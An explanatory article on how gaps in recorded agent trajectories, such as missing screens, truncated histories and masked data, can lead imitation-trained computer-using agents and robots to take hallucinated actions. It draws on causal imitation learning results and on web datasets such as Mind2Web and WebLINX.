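# Missing screen context in agent training data and hallucinated actions

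## What agent trajectories record and what they leave out

A computer-using agent is an AI model that operates software much as a person does, by looking at a screen or page and then clicking, typing or running a command. Companies and universities build these agents to browse the web, fill in forms, write code and work in office programs. They train them partly on trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a task that pair what a person or another model observed with the action taken next.

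The agent works in a loop. It starts with an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to rename a file, and an observation, which may be a screenshot, the text of a web page, the contents of a file, or a tool result (the text that a command or search returns). The agent chooses an action, and the harness, which is the software around the model, carries it out and returns the next observation. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or reaches a step limit. In *HybridCUA* (2026), an agent with both a mouse and a command line gets a new screenshot after every action, along with any output from the last command.

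No observation captures the whole state of the computer. In *The GUI Is Not the State*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps. The screen and the next action are identical within each pair, but the correct outcomes differ because earlier steps left a file in a different folder, different text on the clipboard, a list in a different order or a timer at a different point. This is called partial observability, and the usual remedy is to give the agent its history. The agents in *Learn from Weaknesses* (2026), for example, receive every earlier screen and action along with the current screen. The instruction, history and current observation make up the agent's information state, which is the only information it has at that step.

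### One step, written out

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a run in which one of its agents tries to install a home-made extension in Chrome. Here is the second step, slightly condensed:

| Field | Contents at step 2 |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Install in Chrome the extension that sits in the Desktop folder |
| History | Step 1: click the three-dot menu at the top right of the browser |
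| Observation | A screenshot with the Chrome menu open and an "Extensions" entry in it |
| Reasoning | The menu opened as expected; the extensions page should offer a way to load a local extension |
| Action | Click "Extensions": `pyautogui.click(x=0.867, y=0.406)` |

The two numbers place the click as fractions of the screen's width and height. Other formats add or drop fields. The phone trajectories in *STAMP* (2026) include a memory note and a flag for whether the step may be used for training. One human click in *Work2Skill* (2026) comes with its time in the video (3,908 milliseconds) and a caption naming the button, "Calendar". *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) converts 13 datasets into one format that alternates actions and observations. Its entry for a web page has fields for the page's code, its address and its accessibility tree, a text outline of the elements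 on the page, while the screenshot is optional. None of these formats has a field for a second monitor, a phone on the desk or something the person remembered from that morning.

### What the records are for

The simplest use of trajectories is behavior cloning, which trains a model to predict the demonstrator's next action from the recorded observations. The training software cuts a trajectory into single steps, gives the model what came before each action, and adjusts the model to make the recorded action more probable. *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) works through an example from AgentNet, the collection of 22,625 human desktop tasks that Wang and colleagues assembled for OpenCUA. A task of N steps yields N training samples, each containing the instruction, the earlier actions as text, and the current screenshot, with the person's next action as the target.

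Wang and colleagues define the quantity to learn as P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ), the probability of action aᵢ given the instruction I and all the states s and actions a up to that point. Here s is the state of the computer, but the model receives a screenshot instead. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) makes the same substitution and cautions that missing information may degrade performance. The model is therefore trained to predict the person's action even when the screenshot omits the information that prompted it.

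In reinforcement learning, the agent produces its own trajectories by attempting a task many times. A program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. The setup has the same parts that *cua-speedrun* (2026) lists for a benchmark task: an environment in a known starting state, an instruction, and a verification function that scores the trajectory and the final state. Because the same model is both demonstrator and learner, no action can depend on a window that the learner never had. There can still be other gaps, since the verifier may check facts that the agent could not see, and in *CUA-Gym* (2026) the agent may send several actions in one block, which run with no screenshots between them.

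Recorded trajectories also serve as tests. AgentNetBench consists of 100 AgentNet tasks that Wang and colleagues kept out of training. At each step, the model sees the recorded situation and proposes an action. The action counts as correct if the click lands inside a box around the right target or the typed text is close enough to the recorded text. Often more than one action is acceptable, so the annotators listed several by hand. The *T2T Technical Report* (2026) applies this test with one screenshot per step and the earlier actions as text. A model trained on trajectories synthesized from video tutorials scored 65.23%, compared with 63.56% for its base model. A miss may mean that the agent chose badly or that the person in the recording knew something the test does not show, and the score does not distinguish between them.

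### The clerk and the expense form

An accounts clerk might have an employee's travel expense form open in one window and her own email in another. She reads a message from the employee's manager that settles whether the company will pay for the trip, then returns to the form and clicks Approve or Reject. The recording software covers only the window with the form, so the log contains the form and her click but not the message that determined her choice.

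Over a month, the log fills with such pairs. Two forms may match down to the amount, yet one ends in Approve and the other in Reject because of an email that the data doesn't include. Behavior cloning cannot recover that email, so it can only push the model toward the mix of approvals and rejections in the log. The model also learns from this data never to look anything up, which may be worse. A sensible agent would open the mailbox or ask, but no recorded step shows either, and an offline test built from the log would mark both as wrong unless an annotator had allowed them.

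Adding written reasoning to the training data can make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues first trained an agent by direct imitation, and it completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. So they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write reasoning for each recorded step. Claude starts from the action and writes the thoughts that lead to it. To explain the clerk's Reject, it would have to find a reason in a form that contains none. The pipeline checks each step and leaves faulty ones out of training, but a plausible invented reason is hard to catch when the checker is also missing the email.

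### Where observations get lost

The email is an example of the simplest kind of loss, in which nobody captured the information. A login code can be lost the same way. It arrives on a phone, so the record shows the person typing six digits but not where they came from. Workplace logging could produce many such gaps. In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that new software would log their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications to train agents, with only occasional snapshots of the screen, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). A click made between two snapshots is recorded without the screen the person saw at that moment. Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026) reports that by June employees could also pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time.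 Meta has since suspended the programme, after protests and an internal leak of the data, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

Other observations are lost because the software captures the screen at the wrong moment. For example, a person may read a notification that a meeting has moved, and it may disappear before the next frame is captured. Datasets also differ in whether a frame shows the screen before or after the action, so *VeriCUA* (2026), a system that checks recorded runs, requires each dataset to declare which it uses. AgentNet uses the frame before the action. For mouse clicks, it uses a frame from before the pointer began to move, since a pointer already resting on the button would reveal where to click. This precaution is reasonable, but the earlier frame may not show a menu that opens only when the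 pointer passes over it. *CUA-Suite* (2026) avoids the choice of frame by releasing about 55 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second, though screen video still omits anything the person sees off screen, such as a message on their phone.

Length limits remove more context. Screenshots take a lot of compute to process, so developers limit how many a model receives, and an order number from the second screen is gone when the person types it on the ninth. OpenCUA's models use three screenshots by default, while the average AgentNet task takes 18.6 steps. The samples in *OS-Wizard* (2026) hold the current screenshot and at most four earlier ones. Text is also shortened, and *VeriCUA* cuts the names of page elements to 110 characters. Limited history also causes problems in live use. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark built on Salesforce software, describes agents that lose track of their own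 progress when their history consists of past actions plus the latest screenshot. One of them missed an "Add" button at step 28, and a list of past actions may record such a click without showing that it failed.

Masking private information can also remove the reason for an action. If a bank balance is blacked out, the record no longer shows why the user paid or waited. *CAPED* (2026) covers private regions with a blue-gray block and replaces names with placeholders such as [PERSON_1], so that an agent can still tell people apart. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels each private region in 4,080 screenshots by whether the task needs it. Under masking, the plans of closed general-purpose models stayed closer to the originals than those of specialised screen agents. Both projects mask screens before a working agent sees them, but the same masks on training data would hide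 the reasons for some recorded clicks. AgentNet's reviewers instead reject any task that contains private information, which makes the dataset smaller but avoids such gaps in the records.

Information lost in conversion between formats is harder to notice. If a spreadsheet shows an overdue invoice in red, the text export keeps the words but not the colour. Song and colleagues leave extending their common format to images and screen recordings for future work. AgentNet's software reduces thousands of raw mouse and keyboard events to a short list of actions and treats pointer movement mostly as preparation for a click, so a pause over an icon to read its tooltip can be lost.

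Finally, developers may have an observation but not show it to the model during training. For example, a traveller compares fares in two browser tabs and books the cheaper one. The recording includes both tabs, but the training sample for the last click shows only the second. The samples in *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* leave out every past screenshot by design. This loss is the easiest to repair because anyone with the recording can put the screens back, whereas no one can restore the clerk's email.

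### Wrong actions and hallucinated actions

A wrong action is one that fails or is worse than another the agent could have taken. A hallucinated action presupposes something the agent's available information does not support, such as a click on a button that is not there. Many actions are both, but some are only one or the other. At step 4 of the Chrome run, the agent sees no way to load a local extension and follows a link to the Chrome Web Store in case the store offers one. The link leads to a sign-in page, and the agent has to turn back. This action was wrong but hardly hallucinated, because the link was on the screen and the agent treated its idea as a guess.

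The expense form is the opposite case. An agent that has seen no email but clicks Approve as though the manager had agreed is acting on an imagined fact, even when the manager did agree. The clerk's identical click was sound because she had read the message. So whether an action is hallucinated depends on what information the actor had, and nobody can tell from the click alone. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise measures an agent against the best it could have done with its own information, whereas *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to a much wider range of overconfident errors.

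Missing context in the training data could teach agents to act on imagined state, as the clerk's log illustrates. But an agent may also click a button that isn't there because it ignored a screen it did have, because training rewarded lucky guesses over asking questions, or because the harness dropped an observation during the run. These failures can look the same from the outside. To test whether missing context is the cause, an experimenter would train two copies of one model on the same clicks, one with the email in the record and one without, and then count how often each approves a form when no email has arrived.

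## Imitating an expert who saw more: the prize-or-frog problem

A game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, is a simpler version of the clerk's missing email. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the game to show how a model that imitates a better-informed expert can treat its own guess as evidence. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The record of her games lists which box she opened and what was inside, but not what she knew beforehand.

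### Two boxes

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the player opens. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, so the expert opens each box in half the games and wins every time. A model trained on the record learns that P(a) = ½ for each box and that P(prize | a) = 1.

Both are correct as predictions about the expert. Anyone who watches her open box 1 can work out where the prize is with Bayes' rule:

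P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 is the probability that she opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1, and the 0 is the probability that she opens it when the prize is in box 2. Her choice reveals what she knew, so a spectator should be certain that the box she opens contains the prize.

When the model plays the game itself, it can't see where the prize is, so it picks a box according to P(a), which is a coin toss, and wins half the time. But it still predicts what comes next the way it learned to from the expert's games. With "opened box 1" in its history, it computes P(prize | a = 1) = 1, as if the expert had made the choice. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

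The correct calculation uses the do-operator, a notation from the theory of cause and effect. P(prize | a) is the probability of a prize when the action came about in the usual way, which here means that an informed expert chose it. P(prize | do(a)) is the probability when someone sets the action without regard to its usual causes. A coin toss picks box 1 with the same probability q wherever the prize is, so q replaces both the 1 and the 0:

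P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The model's own choice therefore gives it no evidence about the prize. If the model could see θ, the two calculations would give the same result, because the action would add no information.

In longer games the error can build on itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best but is careless, playing it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator without this knowledge tries a machine and loses. The loss should cut the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, to a third of what they were. But if the imitator also treats its own choice as the expert's, it multiplies those odds by six, because the expert plays the best machine six times as often as any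 other. Together, the two updates double the odds after a loss.

In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, this imitator settled on a wrong machine, playing it 19 times in one of them. An imitator that treated its own plays as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each of its three runs.

Language-model agents are open to the same error because the harness feeds their own actions back to them as history at every step. Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy they call counterfactual teaching. The agent takes its own action, the expert then reveals what she would have done, and training makes her action more probable while the agent's action stays in the history. This requires an expert who is available to answer. With recordings alone, the game cannot continue once the agent departs from the recorded action. The rest of another recording can't be used instead, because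 the prize may have been in a different box. Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem in 2021 and pointed out that more data of the same kind would not solve it. Datasets of human desktop recordings, such as AgentNet, are this kind of data.

### The expense form in numbers

Suppose that managers agree to 70% of trips, that the clerk always follows the email, and that nothing on the form hints at the answer. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that the best possible clone learns the average of the expert's choices over all the situations that look the same to it. Here, that means choosing Approve with probability 0.7 and Reject with probability 0.3.

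| What the agent does | How often it matches the manager's answer |
|---|---|
| Approves 70% of forms at random and rejects the rest | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% |
| Approves every form | 70% |
| Opens the email first | 100% |

A clone that samples from its learned probabilities gets 58%, and one that always takes the most probable action gets 70%. An offline test built from the log would still set the target at 100%, because the clerk's clicks are the answer key. Jin and colleagues call the behaviour implied by such an answer key an "oracle" policy, since it may use a page's code or a replay of later events. In general, an agent limited to its own observations cannot match it.

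Self-delusion occurs after the click. In the log, every Approve follows a favourable email, so a model that conditions on its own Approve computes the probability that the manager agreed as (1 × 0.7) / (1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3) = 1. The correct probability is still 0.7, as it was before the click. Even if the clerk follows the email only nine times in ten, the model's figure is 0.63 / 0.66, or about 95%.

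This matters if the task continues. After each approval, the clerk might write to tell the employee that the manager has agreed to the trip. A clone would learn to send this message after every Approve, including its own, and the message would be false for 30% of the forms it approves blindly.

### Tail lights and car horns

A model could avoid self-delusion and still choose badly. It might click Approve, correctly estimate a 70% chance that the manager agreed, and be wrong on three forms in ten. The cause is ordinary confounding, in which a hidden factor influences both the recorded action and its outcome. Here the hidden factor is the email, which determines both the clerk's click and whether the click was right. Ortega and colleagues treat confounding and self-delusion as unrelated problems. Confounding limits how well an imitator can choose, while self-delusion distorts what it infers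 from a choice it has already made.

Causal imitation learning is the study of when an imitator can match an expert despite a confounder. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the example of drone footage of motorway traffic. The footage shows the position and speed of each car but not the tail lights of the car in front, which the human driver uses to decide when to speed up. In a toy version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the driver always does the right thing, but a clone that exactly reproduces the recorded mix of accelerations for each arrangement of traffic does so half the time.

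A learner can sometimes imitate an expert perfectly despite a missing observation. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns, where the training data has pictures but no sound. Whether a horn sounds depends on the cars in front, behind and to the side. A learner with cameras facing all three ways can infer the horn from the pictures and match the driver perfectly. Without the side cameras, its success rate falls from 1 to 0.5, and no policy can do better.

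Zhang and colleagues turn such examples into a general test for a single decision. The test requires a causal diagram, a drawing of what influences what. Imitation is possible if the learner observes a set of facts that accounts for every link between the expert's action and the outcome, apart from the effect of the action itself. The learner then copies how the expert acted given those facts. If no such set exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee success, but the numbers in the data sometimes still make imitation possible. Ordinary behavior cloning passes the test when the expert and learner have the same inputs.

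When an agent makes several decisions in a row, a later one can make up for an earlier one. For example, an agent might have to save a provisional decision on the expense form before a summary page shows the manager's answer. If its final decision depends only on the summary page, the provisional guess does no harm. Kumor and colleagues extend the test to such sequences. On 10,000 randomly generated models of a case like this, their method came within 0.04% of the expert's average result, compared with 0.26% for a clone that used every available input. Both gaps are small, probably because a wrong guess does less harm in most random models than in the examples with lights and horns.

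These results support a reply that Ortega and colleagues themselves make to the self-delusion argument. They argue that observations are often rich enough to reveal the hidden factor, in which case the problem largely goes away. If the expense form had a field reading "Pre-approved by line manager", losing the email would do no harm. How often real screens contain such clues is an empirical question. The tests for imitability can't settle it without a causal diagram of the work, and nobody has one for a month of office recordings.

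*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes facts that the expert saw and the imitator did not, such as the email, from noise hidden from both. Its method uses the earlier part of each trajectory to correct for both kinds of hidden influence, and it beat previous causal methods on simulated control tasks.

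### Questions the expert never had to ask

The clerk's log contains no lookups, and Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, argues that this is a general hazard. People don't ask about things they already know, so demonstrations by well-informed people contain few questions. A clone asks as rarely as they did, although it knows less and should ask more. Its behaviour is mathematically the same as if it guessed the missing fact and acted as confidently as someone who had observed it. On the expense form, the clone acts as if it had read an email, which it imagines to be favourable 70% of the time.

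That is very close to a hallucinated action, but the equivalence is only in behaviour. A clone may have learned to click Approve on 70% of forms without representing any email. The difference would matter once the agent gives reasons for its actions, since reasoning written after the fact, like OpenCUA's, could teach it to cite an approval it never saw.

Gao thinks the worst part is that the failure is silent. Developers can try to give the model everything the demonstrator knew, but if they forget something, the model guesses and carries on. Conversely, a model with more information than its demonstrator had will gather facts it doesn't need. Differences in skill have the same effect. A clone of someone who is good at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely, even if it has all the same facts.

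Gao thinks reinforcement learning should help because an overconfident agent earns less reward, though this depends on a reward that doesn't favour lucky guesses. Gao's post contains no experiment. It cites made-up facts from GPT-2 and GPT-3, but those could have other causes.

Weihs and colleagues did test a case where the expert never demonstrates what the learner needs. The agent chooses among four doors. The first has a lock with a fixed code, and opening it earns 1 point. The other three open freely, but only one of them, chosen at random each time, earns 2 points, and the other two lose 2 points each. An expert who knows the winning door walks straight through it. An agent that imitates the expert without knowing the winning door picks one of the three at random and can expect (2 − 2 − 2) / 3, or −⅔ of a point. It would do better to work out the code by trial and error and take the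 1 point, but it can't learn this from an expert who never touches the lock.

In the experiment, the best result from pure imitation was −0.59. Imitation combined with ordinary reinforcement learning did better but still lost points, at −0.17. Weihs and colleagues' method reached 1 by imitating the expert only where the student could reproduce her choices, and learning from reward elsewhere. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) also attributes the problem to the lack of exploration in the demonstrations, since an expert who sees everything has no need to explore. For an expense agent, opening the mailbox is the equivalent of working out the code.

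### When the agent can find out later

An agent that doesn't know the hidden fact at the start may learn it as it acts. In the slot machine game, a few dozen plays are usually enough to identify the best machine. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows which learners can take advantage of this. It compares off-policy learners, which train only on recordings of the expert, with on-policy learners, which also train on situations they reached through their own actions. Both kinds receive the history of the current game.

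A simulation with five machines ran for 2,000 rounds, averaged over 100 trials, at different rates of expert error and false feedback. The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The off-policy learner matched the expert only at some combinations of the two rates, and a slight change in either could make it fail. When it failed, it chose a machine at random and stayed with it, so its chance of being right was still one in five after 2,000 rounds. Developers of self-driving cars had already seen this behavior in models that kept repeating their last steering or braking command.

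Swamy and colleagues found a similar pattern in two simulated running robots. The expert knew the target speed, which changed from one run to the next. In one task the learner was told only whether it was running too fast or too slow, and in the other it learned the target after 200 steps. Adding the last five steps of history made behavior cloning worse in both tasks. It did not cause a comparable drop for DAgger, an on-policy method much like counterfactual teaching, in which the student acts and the expert labels the situations it reaches with the action she would have taken. A longer history therefore doesn't always help a clone, although the effect of screenshot history on computer-using agents has to be tested separately.

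The mathematical guarantee for on-policy learners requires that the history eventually reveal the hidden fact and that the agent be able to recover from its early mistakes. The expense form may not meet either condition. After a wrong approval, the form closes and the money goes out. Asking the clerk to label the agent's situations wouldn't help much, because she would answer Approve or Reject from her knowledge of the email. To answer "open the mailbox", she would have to consider what the agent could see.

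### Changing what the demonstrator sees

If missing information causes these failures, the size of the gap between what the teacher and the student can see should affect the results. Weihs and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent searches for a goal and can see only a few squares around it. They varied how far the student and its teacher could each see, and trained 25 students for each pairing. When both saw equally far, the students came close to the best possible result. They did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther, although the largest gap didn't always produce the worst student.

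*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) tests this more directly. In one task, an agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has to reach one of the four corners. The teacher knows which corner, but the student does not. The teacher succeeds every time, while a student trained to imitate it succeeds 24% of the time, about what a single guess would achieve. The student could succeed without the teacher's knowledge, since visiting all four corners takes 28 moves and it has 60. Students that learned from reward instead of imitation succeeded every time. On two other navigation tasks, students trained to imitate perfect teachers scored 12% and 28%.

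Mammadov and colleagues then repeated the training but gave the students the teacher's observations. All the imitation methods now matched or approached the teacher. This is strong evidence that the missing information caused the failures, since the tasks and training methods stayed the same.

In the same study, on-policy training with DAgger raised the three scores only to 38%, 15% and 84%. In the task with the 15% score, the student sees just the three squares in front of it and has to turn to look for obstacles. The teacher sees in all directions, so its advice rarely includes looking around. In Mammadov and colleagues' own solution, the teacher learns the task using only information that the student could also recover, and its students scored between 98% and 100%.

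Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, varied what human demonstrators could see. People steered a robot arm by camera to insert pegs into matching holes. Some saw the full image, while others saw it with the hole's shape masked and had to explore to find the fit. The recordings kept the unmasked image in both cases, so the two robots trained on the same kind of input and differed only in whose behaviour they copied. After training on a square and a star, the robot that copied fully sighted people inserted two unfamiliar shapes, a plus and an ellipse, in 20% and 17% of attempts. The robot that copied blindfolded people succeeded in 100% and 96%.

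The recordings of the sighted demonstrators left nothing out, so this is not a test of missing context. The robot trained on them did poorly because the demonstrators had gone straight to the answer for each shape, leaving no searching to imitate. In a maze game, blindfolded players took 51.6 steps on average, compared with 28.6 for sighted players, and agents trained to imitate the blindfolded players did better on new mazes. Adding recordings of sighted players until the total number of steps matched did not close the gap. Zisselman and colleagues derive a bound in which part of the error on new tasks grows with √(I/m), where I is how much the demonstrator knows about the particular task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated.

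Blindfolding the demonstrators helps only up to a point. When Zisselman and colleagues covered the picture in heavy noise instead, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot's success rate on the plus fell back to 21%. A company recording office work could try the milder step of asking the clerk to start each form without having read her email, so that the recording shows her opening the mailbox whenever she needs information from it.

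Most of these students were small networks trained from scratch. A language model already knows that expense claims need approval and might look for the email without ever having seen a clerk do so. But some evidence suggests that privileged information can hurt language models too. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as a worked solution. In one experiment it describes, this extra information lowered reasoning models' scores by up to 17% in relative terms. The review concludes that extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it at test time and harmful if the student has to assume it. By that standard, the information in the email is safe if the agent can open the mailbox and has learned to do so.

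### Robots that carry on after a missed grasp

Some robots already act as if their last action had worked when it hadn't. For example, a robot might close its gripper on empty air, move it across the kitchen and open it over the sink. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call this state hallucination in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, where they studied two widely used models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They count a grasp as hallucinated only if the gripper closes without touching the object, so letting an object slip does not count.

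In simulated pick-and-place tasks, at least one such event occurred in 70% of runs with the model OpenVLA and 40% of runs with π0.5. Some of the tests altered the lighting and backgrounds, so these rates may overstate how often it happens in familiar settings. During the failures, the two models gave less weight to the parts of the image showing the gripper and the object, and particular patterns of internal activity became stronger. Lee and colleagues retrained the models to suppress those patterns, which cut the rates to 44% for OpenVLA and 22.9% for π0.5. OpenVLA's success rate rose from 26% to 58%.

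The behaviour looks like self-delusion, with the robot treating its closed gripper as proof that it holds something. The demonstrations might encourage this if people rarely close the gripper on nothing, because the recordings would then contain few missed grasps to recover from. But Lee and colleagues did not compare models trained on different demonstrations, so their study does not identify training data as the cause. Their findings on attention fit at least as well with the explanation that the model failed to use the camera image, which showed both the gripper and the object.

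## Web browsing records: Mind2Web and page snapshots

A recording of someone browsing the web may lack the fact that explains an action, unlike the robots' camera images. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded paid workers carrying out 2,350 tasks, such as comparing air fares or finding a minivan to rent, on 137 real websites. The researchers stored the page at every step and described their methods in enough detail to show where information was lost.

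### How a worker's session became a record

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker proposed tasks for a website and then demonstrated the accepted ones in a recording tool with two windows, a browser and a control panel. To take a step, the worker clicked an element on the page, which the tool highlighted while blocking the click. The worker then chose an operation in the control panel, and the tool carried it out in the browser. For actions that would affect other people, such as booking an appointment, the tool offered a fake click, which it recorded like any other click but never performed. The record therefore doesn't show the result of the booking.

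For each step, Mind2Web includes the chosen element, the operation and any typed text. It also includes the page's HTML, a tree of the page's elements with their layout, and enough information to render the page as a screenshot. Separate files contain the network traffic and a trace of the whole session.

The recordings leave out what workers learned before recording began. Deng and colleagues asked workers to explore the site and practise the task first, closing any pop-ups so that these would not reappear. The workers then returned to the homepage and started again with the recorder on, already knowing which menu led to the right page. Like the recordings of sighted people steering the robot arm, these recordings therefore show none of the searching, and they rarely show anyone closing a cookie banner.

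A snapshot also leaves out other tabs and, like AgentNet's screenshots, can miss a hover menu. The recording tool had a separate hover operation, but the final dataset merges it with clicking. A page that was still loading can look like a page with no results. The network log might resolve some of these cases, but Deng and colleagues did not use it in their models.

Deng and colleagues repaired one kind of gap by hand. The workers had invented the tasks, so they could act on details they had never written down. A worker might filter for red cars, for example, when her description didn't mention a colour. The researchers checked each description against the recorded actions and edited 390 of the 2,350, about one in six. That share roughly indicates how often a description failed to explain the actions, although some edits may have been minor. Since the agent receives the edited description,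 it has the reason for actions that the original left unexplained.

### One step through the processing

One task is to compare fares from Springfield, Illinois, to Austin, Texas. The worker has already entered both cities, and the model has to predict her next action.

An average page in the dataset has 1,135 elements, which made whole pages expensive to give to a language model in 2023. A cleaning program therefore removes elements that are invisible or carry little meaning, leaving 580 on average. In the training data, the program keeps 94.7% of the correct elements, so about one step in nineteen is missing the element that the worker chose.

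A small language model then scores the remaining elements against the task description and the earlier actions, and the top 50 make the shortlist. On the test tasks, the correct element often fell off:

| Test tasks | Correct element missing from shortlist | Steps the best model got right |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar websites | 11.1% | 52.0% |
| New websites in familiar fields | 14.7% | 38.9% |
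| New fields, such as government services | 14.3% | 39.6% |

A larger model makes the final choice. It receives the shortlisted elements in groups of up to five, along with their neighbours on the page, and can choose "None of the above" for any group. If it picks elements from several groups, it chooses again among those, until one element is left or it has rejected them all.

The model receives earlier actions as text, such as a note that the worker typed "SPRINGFIELD" into the departure field. It does not receive the earlier pages, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this hides useful changes, such as a dropdown menu that appears after a button click.

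### Why "None of the above" matters

In one example question for the Springfield trip, the options are a Hotel tab, a block of date fields and a list of links that includes United's TikTok page. The right answer is "None of the above" because the worker's next action was on a different element, although the date fields look plausible since the task gives a date.

When the correct element is missing from the shortlist, "none of the above" is the right answer for every group. The test still counts the step as a miss because the agent has not found the element. But the model has not invented one, and a live agent could respond by scrolling or requesting a longer shortlist.

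If developers instead trained a model to write out the worker's chosen element from the same shortened page, examples where the shortening had removed that element would make the model more likely to name something it could not see. Training the model to answer "None of the above" in those cases teaches it to check whether the element is there.

Deng and colleagues trained models of both designs at the same size. On familiar websites, the model that wrote out its answer chose the right element 20.2% of the time, compared with 43.6% for the multiple-choice model. However, the designs differ in more than the "None of the above" option, and the comparison did not count how often either model named an absent element. To test the option's effect more directly, an experimenter could delete the correct element from some of the stored training pages, train one copy of a model to answer "None of the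 above" on those pages and another to name the deleted element, and then count how often each copy names absent elements on new pages.

The "None of the above" option can also make a model too cautious. GPT-3.5, which received three worked examples instead of training, chose the right element only about 20% of the time. Deng and colleagues think this was partly because it picked that option too readily, on the grounds that the task could not be finished on the current page.

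The method works because developers know which element the worker chose and can check whether it is in the model's input. It doesn't help when the element is present but the reason for choosing it is missing. On the expense form, Approve and Reject are both on the screen, so the training answer would never be "None of the above". The clerk's log would need an option like "not enough information", and only someone who knew about the email could say where it applied.

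### Recording the conversation as well

Splitting the work between two people who have to talk can get such reasons into the record. In *WebLINX* (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024), an instructor told a navigator what to do by chat, and only the navigator controlled the browser. An instructor who wants to see only Japan Airlines flights has to ask for them, and the request becomes part of the data. The collection has 2,337 demonstrations on 155 websites, and chat messages make up 39% of its roughly 100,000 recorded turns. If the clerk had to instruct a colleague this way, she would probably write that the manager had agreed to the trip, or at least tell the colleague to click Approve.

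WebLINX also records switches between tabs, which occur in about a third of the demonstrations, so web work often involves more than one page, at least when people can choose longer tasks. When the navigator copies something, the record includes the copied text, so a phone number copied in one tab is still in the record after a switch to another. If the navigator reads the number and types it instead, the record shows the typing but doesn't link it to the page where the number appeared. The models receive less than the full record, since their history is limited to five actions and five chat messages, with no past pages or screenshots.

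Timing caused further gaps. The browser could supply only one screenshot every half second, so Lù and colleagues used the session video to match late screenshots to the right actions. Navigators also sometimes acted before a page had finished loading, and reviewers marked the step as invalid if the screenshot did not show enough to support the action. This checks directly for missing context, but only when the cause was an unfinished page load.

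Even the best models trained on this data sometimes clicked links that did not exist. These are hallucinated actions, but they don't show that gaps in the record caused them. GPT-4V, which could see screenshots and was not trained on WebLINX, made errors that look more like a failure to use the screen. It once tried to close and reopen delivery details that were already open, and once typed an email address into a password field. It scored 10.4 out of 100 across the out-of-domain tests, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo, which received only text and scored 10.7.

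### Auditing the stored pages

A direct measure of missing context would be the share of recorded actions that nobody could justify from the stored page. This share can't be calculated for some datasets, such as Mind2Web-Live, a later collection of tasks on live sites that identified its pages only by web address. According to *Region4Web* (2026), the sites have since changed and the original pages can't be recovered.

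Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Guides That Cause Actions*, come closest to such an audit. They built a dataset of 5,293 steps from successful runs on WebArena, a set of self-hosted practice websites. The screenshots came from revisiting each step's address. A page can change without its address changing, for instance when someone fills in a form, so the revisited page may not show the change. Gan and colleagues flagged 59% of steps as possibly out of date for this reason.

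A model they trained to predict actions got 37.2% of the flagged steps right, compared with 47.2% of the others. We would expect this gap if stale screenshots left out something useful, but steps that stay on one page may be harder for other reasons, such as having more fields to fill in. The scores also don't separate hallucinated actions from other wrong ones.

Gan and colleagues then had three AI models check 465 steps whose labels looked suspicious. In 225 of them, a majority of the models agreed that the label pointed to the wrong element. On one page, the instruction was to open the Reports menu, but the label pointed to "Pending Reviews". In another 128 steps, a majority found no marked element that matched the action. A majority confirmed the original label in only 54 steps, and the models reached no majority on the remaining 58. These proportions don't apply to the whole dataset,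 because the team picked steps that looked wrong. The audit did not cover gaps like the clerk's missing email.

### Mistakes without consequences

Mind2Web's records contain few mistakes because workers could discard a wrong selection and reviewers removed unnecessary steps. A model trained on them therefore gets few examples of the page that follows an error.

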